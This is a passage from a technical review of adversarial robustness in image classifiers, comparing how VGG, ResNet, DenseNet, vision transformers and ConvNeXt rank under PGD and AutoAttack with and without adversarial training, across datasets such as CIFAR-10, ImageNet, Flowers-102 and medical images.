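*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises the more basic objection that the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. It considers a version with a single weak feature and η = 3. Suppose an input from class +1 has a strong feature of −1, and the attack moves its weak feature from 3 to −3. Both features now point to class −1, so it is reasonable for a classifier to change its answer. By contrast, a change of 8/255 to a photograph of a cat doesn't turn it into a photograph of a dog.

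*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because pictures of different classes in the usual datasets lie far apart. Consistent with this, Risse and colleagues' closest CIFAR-10 pair differed by up to 27% of the pixel range. A classifier could in principle be accurate on these images and resist changes of 8/255, but standard training may not find one.

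Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that real images do contain non-robust features, the useful but fragile patterns that batch normalization seems to encourage. To test whether such patterns are enough to learn from, they:

1. took each CIFAR-10 training image and chose a new class for it at random;
2. perturbed the image slightly until an ordinarily trained network put it in the new class;
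3. gave it the new class as its label, so that a person would see, say, a dog labelled "cat";
4. trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

The new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after training on the original images. In a second version of the experiment, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so the features a person could see consistently matched the wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the perturbations must have carried information about the classes.

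Ilyas and colleagues also made training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these images without adversarial training had substantial accuracy under attack, so fragile patterns in the data cause at least part of the vulnerability. They don't cause all of it, because Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn anything useful about the classes.

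A design that is better at picking up fragile patterns will classify more clean images correctly but also give the attacker more patterns to exploit, so higher accuracy could plausibly come with lower robustness. Benz and colleagues' normalized networks seem to be an example. But another design could gain accuracy by making better use of shapes and other robust features, and its robustness would then rise too.

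### Do VGG, ResNet and DenseNet use the same patterns?

Different network designs use similar patterns, with some differences. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on mislabelled images whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The better a design then did on ordinary test images, the more often adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that design. Some designs evidently learn ResNet-50's fragile patterns more readily than others. But a design that learns them badly may have other fragile patterns, so the experiment doesn't show how the five would rank under direct PGD attack.

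Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, studied which image components networks use. Singular value decomposition writes each colour channel of an image as a sum of simple row-and-column patterns, ordered from strongest to faintest. Keeping only the first k patterns gives a rank-k image, which is blurry when k is small. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy rose steeply between about rank 50 and rank 100, although the patterns added in that range mean little to a person.

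DenseNet-201 and VGG-19 behaved much like ResNet-50, except that VGG-19 depended more on the fainter components. Jere and colleagues suggest that this could make VGG-19 more vulnerable, but they did not test this by attacking it. VGG-19 is also the least accurate of the three, which fits poorly with the idea that accurate networks are the ones that exploit faint patterns.

They also trained ResNet-50 on images with the faint components removed, then attacked it with 20 steps of targeted PGD at 4/255:

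| Training images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, full | 78.35% | 95.87% |
| ImageNet, rank 100 | 73.99% | 81.81% |
| ImageNet, rank 30 | 69.07% | 73.19% |
| CIFAR-10, full | 95.21% | 99.93% |
| CIFAR-10, rank 5 | 91.54% | 99.27% |

On ImageNet, the network became less accurate and harder to fool, with no change to its design. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell by almost four points but its robustness barely improved, so losing accuracy doesn't by itself make a network more robust.

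Su and colleagues also tested how often adversarial examples made on one network fool another, using all 306 ordered pairs of their networks. With a large budget, iterative FGSM examples made on a ResNet, VGG or DenseNet network nearly always fooled others in the same family, but they often did much worse outside it. Examples made on VGG were the exception and fooled most other networks too. Su and colleagues suggest that this is because VGG consists of plain convolutions, which all the other designs contain in some form.

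Ravikumar and colleagues found the same imbalance with PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Examples made on VGGs fooled ResNets more often than examples made on ResNets fooled VGGs, even though the researchers counted only images that both networks classified correctly. ResNets may be easier to fool in general, which is a simpler explanation than that they have learned VGG's fragile patterns and others too. It took smaller changes to fool the study's ResNet-18 than its VGG-11, so a perturbation only partly suited to ResNet-18 may still fool it.

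Perturbation size strongly affects how many adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. Rozsa and colleagues stopped at the smallest change that fooled the first network, and far fewer examples carried over, only 29% from VGG-16 to VGG-19 and 12% from ResNet-101 to ResNet-50. In their tests, examples made on ResNets, rather than VGGs, generally carried over best, probably because fooling the ResNets had required larger changes.

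### Storing more features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to how networks store features. A layer with n units can hold n features without overlap, each along its own direction. It can hold many more through superposition, in which the directions overlap slightly. This works well as long as only a few features are active at once.

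An attacker can exploit this overlap. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. If one of them becomes active at strength 0.05, it adds only 0.005 to the first feature, which has little effect. An attacker who activates all 50 at that strength adds 0.25. These false signals then feed into the next layer, where they can add up again in the same way.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer, the networks stored more of them, and an attack of fixed relative size caused more damage. However, vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training instead reduced the number of features stored per unit.

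The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct, because there is no known way to set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a small number of features, on ResNet-18s. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained versions, which suggests that the features in those networks overlap less. In the last stage, PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that superposition caused the vulnerability.

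If the theory is right, storing fewer features makes a network more robust but leaves it less information to classify with, which lowers its accuracy. The theory attributes fragility to crowding, so a wider network could store the same features with less overlap and be just as accurate but harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute fragility to patterns in the data, and greater width would not obviously prevent a network from learning those. Gorton and Lewis did not compare architectures, and the theory can't predict how VGG, ResNet and DenseNet would rank without an estimate of how many features each one stores.

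### Networks that are both more accurate and more robust

Many of the 326 ImageNet models evaluated by Hesse and colleagues have both higher clean accuracy and higher robustness scores than older networks. The robustness score is the geometric mean of accuracy under FGSM and under ten-step PGD at 8/255, each divided by clean accuracy. ResNet-50 has 76% clean accuracy and a robustness score of 0.03, while ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network from 2023, has 87% clean accuracy and a score of 0.28.

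Much of that advantage may depend on which attack is used. Under AutoAttack, nearly all the models without adversarial training scored below 0.1. One recent training recipe, which runs for 600 epochs, raised the average score of 19 networks from 0.12 to 0.47 under the weaker FGSM and PGD attacks, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 under AutoAttack. ConvNeXtV2-B is one of a group of networks first trained on unlabeled images. Under FGSM and PGD, that group scored 0.24 while comparable networks scored 0.16, but both groups scored 0.07 under AutoAttack.

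Hesse and colleagues report that accuracy and robustness remained positively correlated under AutoAttack, which makes it hard to argue that greater accuracy generally makes networks more fragile. But the 326 models also differ in training data, training method and basic design, so the correlation doesn't show how making one of these networks more accurate, with nothing else changed, would affect its robustness.

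Newer networks are also close to 88.2% accuracy, where Su and colleagues' line reaches zero distortion. The most accurate of Hesse and colleagues' five top-ranked models already has 88%. A correctly classified image always needs some change before the answer flips, so the line must stop fitting near that accuracy. For ConvNeXtV2-B, the line predicts that a distortion of less than one pixel level is enough to reach a random class. Running the 2018 attack on ConvNeXtV2-B and VGG-16, with the same photographs and image size, would test this prediction.

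## What happens to the ranking after adversarial training?

VGG still does worst of the three families after adversarial training, but whether DenseNet beats ResNet depends on the dataset. DenseNet-121 outperforms a much larger ResNet on CIFAR-10 but loses to ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A network's PGD accuracy after standard training poorly predicts its PGD accuracy after adversarial training. The effect of design is also hard to separate from the effects of size and training recipe, because the highest scores come from large networks with long, carefully tuned training.

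### Why might robustness need a larger network?

Adversarial training is a min-max problem, since it minimizes the loss that the attacker maximizes. Each training step treats the images PGD produced as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes the best attack. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the image that maximizes it. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an attacker who finds the true maximum. The loss of a ReLU network isn't smooth, and PGD isn't guaranteed to find the maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their training runs.

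Robust weights must also exist for training to find them, and a network that can separate the clean images may be too simple to separate them by a large enough margin. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, class A has points at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and class B has one at (1, 0.3). The line x₂ = 0.15 separates the classes. With a budget of 0.2, an attacker can move the class A points up to (0, 0.2) and (2, 0.2). Any linear classifier that outputs A at both points must also output A halfway between them, at (1, 0.2), but the attacker can move the class B point there, so no linear classifier can resist this attack. A classifier with a V-shaped boundary can resist it by outputting B when x₂ > |x₁ − 1| − 0.3, and a network needs two ReLU units to compute that absolute value.

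Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size in 2017. On MNIST, they started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubled its size. The small networks learned from clean images, but PGD training made them assign every image to the same class. As the networks grew, the loss under attack fell. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a copy ten times as wide, and again the larger network fitted the attacked images better. Without adversarial training, the extra width added less than three percentage points of accuracy under PGD. PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%.

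Under adversarial training, making a network larger soon stops improving its accuracy under attack. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) scaled one ResNet design up and down and trained every version against PGD on CIFAR-10. The attack had 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
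|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.3 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17.1 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 38.3 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 68.1 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The first fourfold increase added 3.2 points, and the last 30 million parameters added 0.02 points. Even the smallest version scored higher than Mądry and colleagues' wide ResNet (45.8%), whose layers had several times as many filters, so size did not limit that earlier score.

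### VGG, ResNet and DenseNet trained alike

Huang, Wang and colleagues also trained four very different networks on CIFAR-10 with the same adversarial training method. WRN-34-12 is a 34-layer ResNet with layers twelve times the usual width, and DARTS is a network found by a search program. AutoAttack and PGD both used a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
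|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 million | 86.07% | 54.79% | 50.34% |
| DARTS | 6.6 million | 86.55% | 54.23% | 49.98% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 87.20% | 53.09% | 49.18% |
| VGG-11 | 9.2 million | 77.84% | 45.46% | 39.84% |

After adversarial training, DenseNet-121 ranks first with about a tenth of the wide ResNet's parameters. DARTS is nearly level with it, although the ordinarily trained DARTS in Devaguptapu and colleagues' study kept only 7% under PGD, far behind every hand-designed network. VGG-11 trails by ten points under AutoAttack, but much of that gap existed before the attack. VGG-11 and the wide ResNet each lose 38.0 points from their clean accuracy.

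These scores were measured when each network's PGD accuracy was highest during training. Adversarial training tends to overfit, so robust accuracy on test images falls if training continues too long. By the end of training, the four networks had lost between 2.6 and 4.8 points under AutoAttack, and DARTS had dropped below the wide ResNet. The ranking of networks with similar scores can therefore depend on when training stops.

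The random seed seems to matter less after adversarial training than it may after standard training. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained several CIFAR-10 networks with three seeds each, and the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy was at most 0.3 points. That is small compared with VGG-11's deficit, but not compared with the gap between DenseNet-121 and DARTS.

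On ImageNet, the order of DenseNet and ResNet is reversed. In *EasyRobust*, a toolkit for training and testing robust models, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained their convolutional networks with the same 90-epoch recipe and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 69.51% | 41.04% | 28.5 |
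| ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 34.9% | 30.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.90% | 29.78% | 31.1 |
| VGG-16 | 59.96% | 25.92% | 34.0 |
| VGG-13 | 49.14% | 23.08% | 26.1 |

VGG-13 has the lowest robust accuracy of all 25 models in the comparison, but it loses the fewest points of these five because it started with the lowest accuracy. ResNet-50's five-point lead over DenseNet-121 is far too large to come from the choice of images. After standard training, DenseNet-121 was ahead on ImageNet. Capacity could explain the reversal, since DenseNet-121 has about a third of ResNet-50's parameters and ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave it less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. Nobody has tested this by training a DenseNet scaled up to ResNet-50's size with the same recipe.

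The training method can affect robustness more than the architecture family does. Mao and colleagues also attacked a published ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained with a faster method based on FGSM. It kept 26.24% accuracy, almost nine points less than their own ResNet-50 and about the same as their VGG-16.

### Does the ranking after standard training carry over?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*. They adversarially trained the 6,466 small designs from NAS-Bench-201 that Jung and colleagues had attacked after standard training. Training each design with three seeds on each of three datasets produced about 58,000 networks and took 107,000 GPU hours.

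They then compared the two collections on CIFAR-10 using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows how well the ranking by each measure after standard training matches the ranking by PGD accuracy after adversarial training. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

| Measured after standard training | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
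|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | 0.382 |

A design's clean accuracy after ordinary training predicts its resistance to PGD after adversarial training much better than its PGD accuracy after ordinary training does. At 8/255, an effective attack leaves ordinarily trained networks with almost no accuracy, so their ranking reflects the little accuracy that remains and failures of the attack. Jung and colleagues' PGD also aimed at the least likely class, which made it weaker against some designs than others. The ranking may therefore change after adversarial training mainly because the earlier ranking was unreliable.

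The comparison between datasets supports this reading. Jung and colleagues found that rank correlations between datasets were near zero or negative for every attack except FGSM. After adversarial training, the rankings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet agree closely.

The figure of 0.970 slightly overstates how well clean accuracy distinguishes among good designs, because the collection includes many poor networks that rank low on any measure, and the clean and robust rankings diverge near the top. Still, choosing by clean accuracy sacrifices little PGD accuracy. A search program that picked designs by the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks found ones with an average PGD accuracy of 47.8%, compared with 48.1% when it picked by PGD accuracy. The best design in the collection has 48.2%.

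The ten most robust designs have similar cells, with 3×3 convolutions on most edges and a skip connection on one. With standard training, replacing one convolution with average pooling made Jung and colleagues' most accurate design more robust. With adversarial training, convolutions seem to help on almost every edge, as expected from the capacity argument.

### Where should the layers go?

A ResNet consists of stages, and the feature maps shrink from one stage to the next. Huang, Wang and colleagues started from WRN-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks, and tried 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage. The standard layout ranked 45th of the 125 resulting networks under PGD. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third, with about half the standard network's parameters. The top five all had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

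Total parameter count predicted robust accuracy poorly. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about six points, and some networks with over 80 million did worse than some of these. Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as shortening it. Removing it lowered robust accuracy by two points, so the network still needs some capacity there.

Huang and colleagues explain the benefit with a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For a fully connected network with random weights, each layer contributes a factor of

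(√h_in + √h_out) · σ

where h_in and h_out are the widths on either side of the layer and σ is the typical size of a weight. Wider layers raise the bound if σ stays fixed. But the usual starting weights shrink as layers widen, with σ = √(2/h), and then the factor is 2√2 at any width. The bound therefore doesn't show that wide networks start out more sensitive. Their measurements are better evidence. In trained networks, a smaller last stage reduced how far PGD could move the logits, while a narrower first stage did not.

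The rule transfers only weakly to other architecture families. Narrowing the last part of the network raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 points for VGG-11 and 0.2 points for DenseNet-121. Both gains are small compared with the ten-point gap between the two models.

Huang, Lu and colleagues found a similar rule from more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks. Neither total depth nor total width correlated much with robustness, but the most robust networks had about half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the first two. For a fixed amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. The researchers measured depth relative to width by dividing the total number of blocks by the sum of all blocks and width factors. A standard WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and width factors that sum to 30, so its ratio is 12/42, or 0.29. Robustness peaked at a ratio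 of about 0.7 and fell quickly beyond it.

Their redesigned networks show how much this can matter compared with size:

| Network | Parameters | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 51.66% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 52.80% |
| Redesigned, small | 19.2 million | 54.42% |
| Redesigned, large | 147 million | 56.29% |

Making the standard design seven times as large added 1.1 points. The redesign added 2.8 points while almost halving the number of parameters, though it also changed the blocks.

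ImageNet networks follow much the same pattern. In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng, Xu and colleagues divided each stage's width by its number of blocks and averaged the ratios over all stages but the last. For ResNet-50, whose first three stages have widths of 64, 128 and 256 and 3, 4 and 6 blocks, this gives (21.3 + 32 + 42.7)/3 = 32. The most robust networks had averages between 7.5 and 13.5. Peng and colleagues' replacement for ResNet-50 has stages of 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks and an average of about 9. *RobArch* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, had found these depths to be the best and reported that networks with five or six stages were less robust than those with three or four.

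Three groups working on different datasets agree that a small last stage improves robustness, and two of them also favor deep, narrow networks. The benefit of a small last stage appears to depend on adversarial training. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) tested hundreds of ordinarily trained networks on ImageNet and found that a deeper last stage made them more robust.

### Changing the blocks

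Peng and colleagues changed ResNet-50 one feature at a time while holding its size nearly constant. For these tests, they trained each version with a fast form of adversarial training and attacked it with ten PGD steps at 4/255. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Cumulative change | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7 million | 56.05% | 30.59% |
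| New depths and widths | 25.8 million | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| Gentler downsampling in the first layers | 25.9 million | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2 million | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| Smooth activation function | 26.2 million | 62.02% | 39.65% |

The standard deviations of PGD accuracy were at most 0.31 points, so every step is a real gain under attack. The gentler downsampling raised clean accuracy by 0.15 points, which is not a clear improvement given the standard deviation of 0.45. With full adversarial training, the changes together raised ResNet-50's AutoAttack accuracy from 34.96% to 44.14%. This gain is as large as the gap between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 in Mao and colleagues' comparison, although the modified model is still a ResNet. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 gained only one point.

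The smooth activation function, SiLU, brought one of the two largest improvements. It has a similar shape to ReLU but bends gradually at zero, so the gradients that guide both the attack and the weight updates should be more reliable during training. Huang, Lu and colleagues found a more limited benefit on smaller images. In 100-epoch training, ReLU usually did as well or better, and SiLU did better only when they trained for 400 epochs and averaged the weights. Smooth functions also did badly unless the researchers exempted batch normalization's scale and shift from weight decay.

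The groups disagree about squeeze-and-excitation. Such a block averages each feature map to a single number, passes these numbers through two small layers and uses the output to strengthen or weaken each map. Huang and colleagues found that it lowered robustness unless they added a skip connection around it. Mao and colleagues also saw robustness fall, by 1.3 points for ResNet-50 and 3.9 for ResNet-101. Peng and colleagues blame the reduction ratio, which sets how far the first small layer compresses the numbers. They used a ratio of 4, while Huang and colleagues used 16, and in their tests on wide ResNets robustness fell as the ratio rose. The disagreement can't be due to the dataset alone, since Mao and colleagues used ImageNet too.

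Benz and colleagues found that batch normalization made ordinarily trained networks easier to fool, and that group, layer and instance normalization had a similar effect. But in adversarially trained networks, Huang and colleagues found that batch normalization worked better than those three alternatives. This doesn't show that batch normalization is better than no normalization, which was the most important comparison after standard training.

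### Convolutional networks against vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. Its layers then use self-attention, which updates every patch's vector with a weighted mixture of the others. A convolution, by contrast, combines only neighbouring positions.

Tang and colleagues ranked transformers above convolutional networks against attacks, but they based that ranking on models that had not been adversarially trained. The ranking also changed with the attack. ViT beat ResNet under AutoAttack but lost to it under FGSM. DeiT, a ViT with a different training recipe, beat the ResNet variant ResNeXt under PGD at 0.5/255 but lost at 2/255.

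Their training settings also differed. They trained most convolutional networks with plain gradient descent, but transformers fail to train that way, so they used AdamW, another rule for updating weights, for the transformers. In their tests, AdamW made ordinary ResNets less robust. It is hard to choose a fair setting because the best choice for one family harms the other.

Adversarial training lowered the transformer's clean accuracy less than the ResNet's in these tests. ResNet-50 fell from 76.3% to 57.8%, while ViT-B/16 fell from 66.6% to 60.1%. But ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters, and 66.6% is low for a network of that size. A variant of adversarial training even raised its clean accuracy to 70.0%, so the normally trained ViT-B/16 was probably undertrained.

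Several later papers reject the idea that transformers have a built-in advantage. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), many early claims were based on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bai and colleagues, who found that transformers had no inherent advantage when both kinds of network were trained the same way.

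Mao and colleagues' results show how easily differences in training recipe can create a robustness gap between architectures. Their ViT-S/16 kept 39.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.3 points more than ResNet-50, a network of similar size. They take this as evidence for transformers, but they trained the ViT for 300 epochs with heavier data augmentation and ResNet-50 for 90 epochs. An older published ViT-S/16, trained by other researchers, kept 35.50%, which is 0.6 points more than ResNet-50.

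Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, separated these effects more carefully. They compared ViT-S with ConvNeXt-T, a modernized ResNet of similar size. Both models normally begin with a layer that processes non-overlapping patches. They also built versions that begin with a few ordinary convolutions, whose windows overlap, and then improved the training one step at a time. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255.

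| Cumulative training change | ConvNeXt-T, patches | ConvNeXt-T, convolutions | ViT-S, patches | ViT-S, convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs from random weights | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy data augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

With the first recipe, the standard ConvNeXt-T leads the standard ViT-S by 5.3 points. With convolutional first layers and the second recipe, ViT-S leads by 2.1 points. After the full recipe, ConvNeXt-T leads again by 1.4 points, a difference that could be chance on 5,000 images. Training alone added 11.5 points to the standard ConvNeXt-T and 12.2 to the standard ViT-S, more than any difference between the two designs.

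The new first layers helped ViT-S much more than ConvNeXt-T. Some of the benefit in the lower rows may come from extra training. No pretrained weights existed for the altered networks, so Singh and colleagues first gave them another 100 epochs of standard training. In the top row, which doesn't have this problem, the gain is 2.6 points for ViT-S and 0.5 for ConvNeXt-T.

Peng and colleagues found that overlap helps in a ResNet too. They gave ResNet-50 a first layer that processes 4×4 patches and tested strides of four, three, two and one pixels. PGD accuracy rose with each reduction in stride, from 31.7% without overlap to 33.2% with the most. A smaller stride also preserves more of the image's detail, so overlap may not explain the whole gain.

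Singh and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a network's layout matters at least as much as the choice between attention and convolution. They included a third design, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which keeps ViT's overall shape but replaces self-attention with convolutions. With patch layers, it scored within 0.7 points of ViT-S under all four recipes. ConvNeXt-T, which shrinks its feature maps stage by stage, scored well above both under three of the four. With convolutional first layers, ViT-S beat the isotropic network by 1 to 2.5 points.

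The order changed again under attacks that the networks had not been trained against. With a Euclidean budget of 2, the final ViT-S with convolutional first layers kept 50.4% accuracy and the matching ConvNeXt-T kept 48.4%.

On small images, transformers still tend to rank below convolutional networks after adversarial training. *SORA* (2026) adversarially trained ViT-Small on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of medical images, and found that it generally did worse than the ResNet family. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that ViT-B/16 did worse under every adversarial training method it tested. It attributes this to noisy gradients, which would steer the attack used in training in the wrong direction. Lack of data is another plausible cause, since transformers usually need larger training sets than convolutional networks do.

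### Is ConvNeXt-L's lead over ResNet-101 due to design?

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Both attacks used a budget of 4/255 and the same 1,000 images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
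| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Swin-L is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows and shrinks its feature maps in stages, much as a convolutional network does. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are almost the same size and were trained similarly. They differ by 2.2 points, which is about what chance alone could produce with 1,000 images, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer either family.

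ConvNeXt-L leads ResNet-101 by 17.9 points, but it is more than four times as large, and ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with weaker augmentation. Other experiments roughly indicate how much each difference matters. Peng and colleagues' design changes raised ResNet-101 by 6.5 points with almost no change in size. Singh and colleagues' better training recipe raised the standard ConvNeXt-T by 11.5 points, and their best large model beat their best small one by 6.1. These gains can't be added together because they come from different starting points, but recipe and size together could account for most of the 17.9 points. A model doesn't have to be large to beat ResNet-101, since Singh and colleagues' best small ConvNeXt reached 50.2% with only 28.6 million parameters.

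The RobustBench leaderboard reflects the same mix of influences. When Reznik and colleagues consulted its ImageNet ranking in February 2025, the top 24 models included ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, a smaller version of each and three models built on the two large ones. Very large ResNets had long led the CIFAR-10 ranking. In December 2022, the top six entries all used WRN-70-16 or the even deeper WRN-106-16. Huang, Lu and colleagues' redesigned network, with 19.2 million parameters, came seventh at 63.70%.

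Peng and colleagues took first place on CIFAR-10 in 2023 with a modified WRN-70-16 that scored 71.07% after training with 50 million synthetic images. The unmodified network scored 70.69% with the same training. With plain adversarial training on the original images, the modified network had scored 52.13% and the unmodified one 50.19%. The better training raised both scores by about 20 points and cut the modified network's lead from 1.9 points to 0.4.

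## How does the training data change the ranking?

The ranking of designs can reverse when the images change. Of the five hand-designed networks that Devaguptapu and colleagues attacked, VGG-16 kept the least accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but the most on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs. In a 2022 medical study, an 8-layer ResNet did better than a 50-layer one on chest X-rays but worse on retinal scans. Both reversals are large, but neither study changed only the data, so other causes are possible.

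### VGG-16 on flower photographs

Flowers-102 has 8,189 photographs in 102 classes, with 40 to 258 per class. The networks had standard training, and PGD took ten steps at 8/255, as on the other datasets.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | AutoPGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.24% | 27.59% | 26.74% |
| DenseNet-169 | 97.44% | 18.56% | 16.48% |
| DenseNet-121 | 97.19% | 16.00% | 13.80% |
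| ResNet-50 | 97.31% | 11.36% | 10.01% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.48% | 11.23% | 10.38% |

VGG-16 leads by 9 points under PGD, and it also led under FGSM. Even if the test set had only 1,000 photographs, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.9 points, so the choice of photographs doesn't explain the lead. Only VGG-16 has changed position relative to the other networks, among which the DenseNets are still ahead of the ResNets, as on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

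The ranking may differ on Flowers-102 because its classes look alike and it has very few images of each, about 80 on average, while CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. The number of classes can't explain the difference by itself, because CIFAR-100 has almost as many and VGG-16 came last there. Image size can't either, because VGG-16 came last on both the small CIFAR images and the large ImageNet ones.

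When classes look alike, the correct logit tends to have a smaller lead over the next-highest one, which makes any network easier to fool. That alone would lower every score without changing the order. Similarity could put VGG-16 first only if it hurt the other designs more, which Devaguptapu and colleagues did not test.

A small training set could also distort the measurement. If VGG-16 fitted its few training images early and became the most confident of the five networks, part of its lead may come from a weakness in the attack, which AutoPGD might not reveal. Pretraining is another possible cause, because the paper does not make clear whether these networks started from ImageNet weights.

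Researchers could separate some of these causes using CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. They could train the same architectures once on the 100 class labels and once on the 20 group labels, which would change the number and similarity of the classes but not the images. They could also test the effect of sample size by cutting CIFAR-10 to 500 images per class.

### ResNet-8 and ResNet-50 on medical images

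Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on three medical image collections: 5,863 chest X-rays (two classes), about 17,800 skin lesion images (two classes) and 84,495 retinal scans (four classes). The table gives accuracy after adversarial training, with test budgets in pixel levels.

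| Images and test | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, clean | 94.01% | 88.27% | 84.92% | 89.90% |
| Chest X-rays, PGD at 10/255 | 82.14% | 74.05% | 72.96% | 61.11% |
| Skin lesions, clean | 88.14% | 89.56% | 88.02% | 89.64% |
| Skin lesions, PGD at 1/255 | 82.37% | 74.49% | 80.01% | 74.92% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 78.12% | 71.01% | 62.77% | 88.67% |
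| Retinal scans, PGD at 4/255 | 47.28% | 62.56% | 57.06% | 67.95% |

ResNet-8 beats ResNet-50 by 21 points on chest X-rays and loses by 21 on retinal scans. Rodriguez and colleagues attacked only about 150 images per class, so these differences have standard errors of three to four points. Both are still far too large to come from the choice of images. On both datasets, the network with the best clean accuracy also had the best PGD accuracy.

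But the training budgets also differed. The X-ray networks were trained on changes of 3/255 and attacked with changes of 10/255, while the retinal networks were trained on 10/255 and attacked with only 4/255. Small networks can fail to learn when the training attack is strong, as Mądry and colleagues found on MNIST. ResNet-8's clean accuracy on retinal scans fell from 95.5% with standard training to 78.1% with adversarial training, so it may have been too small for a budget of 10/255. If so, the reversal has as much to do with the training budget as with the scans. Training every network at the same budget would show which matters more.

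The attack also targeted the least likely class. That is the only wrong class when there are two, but the retinal data has four, so the attack skipped two wrong classes that were probably easier to reach. The retinal scores are therefore likely to be too high.

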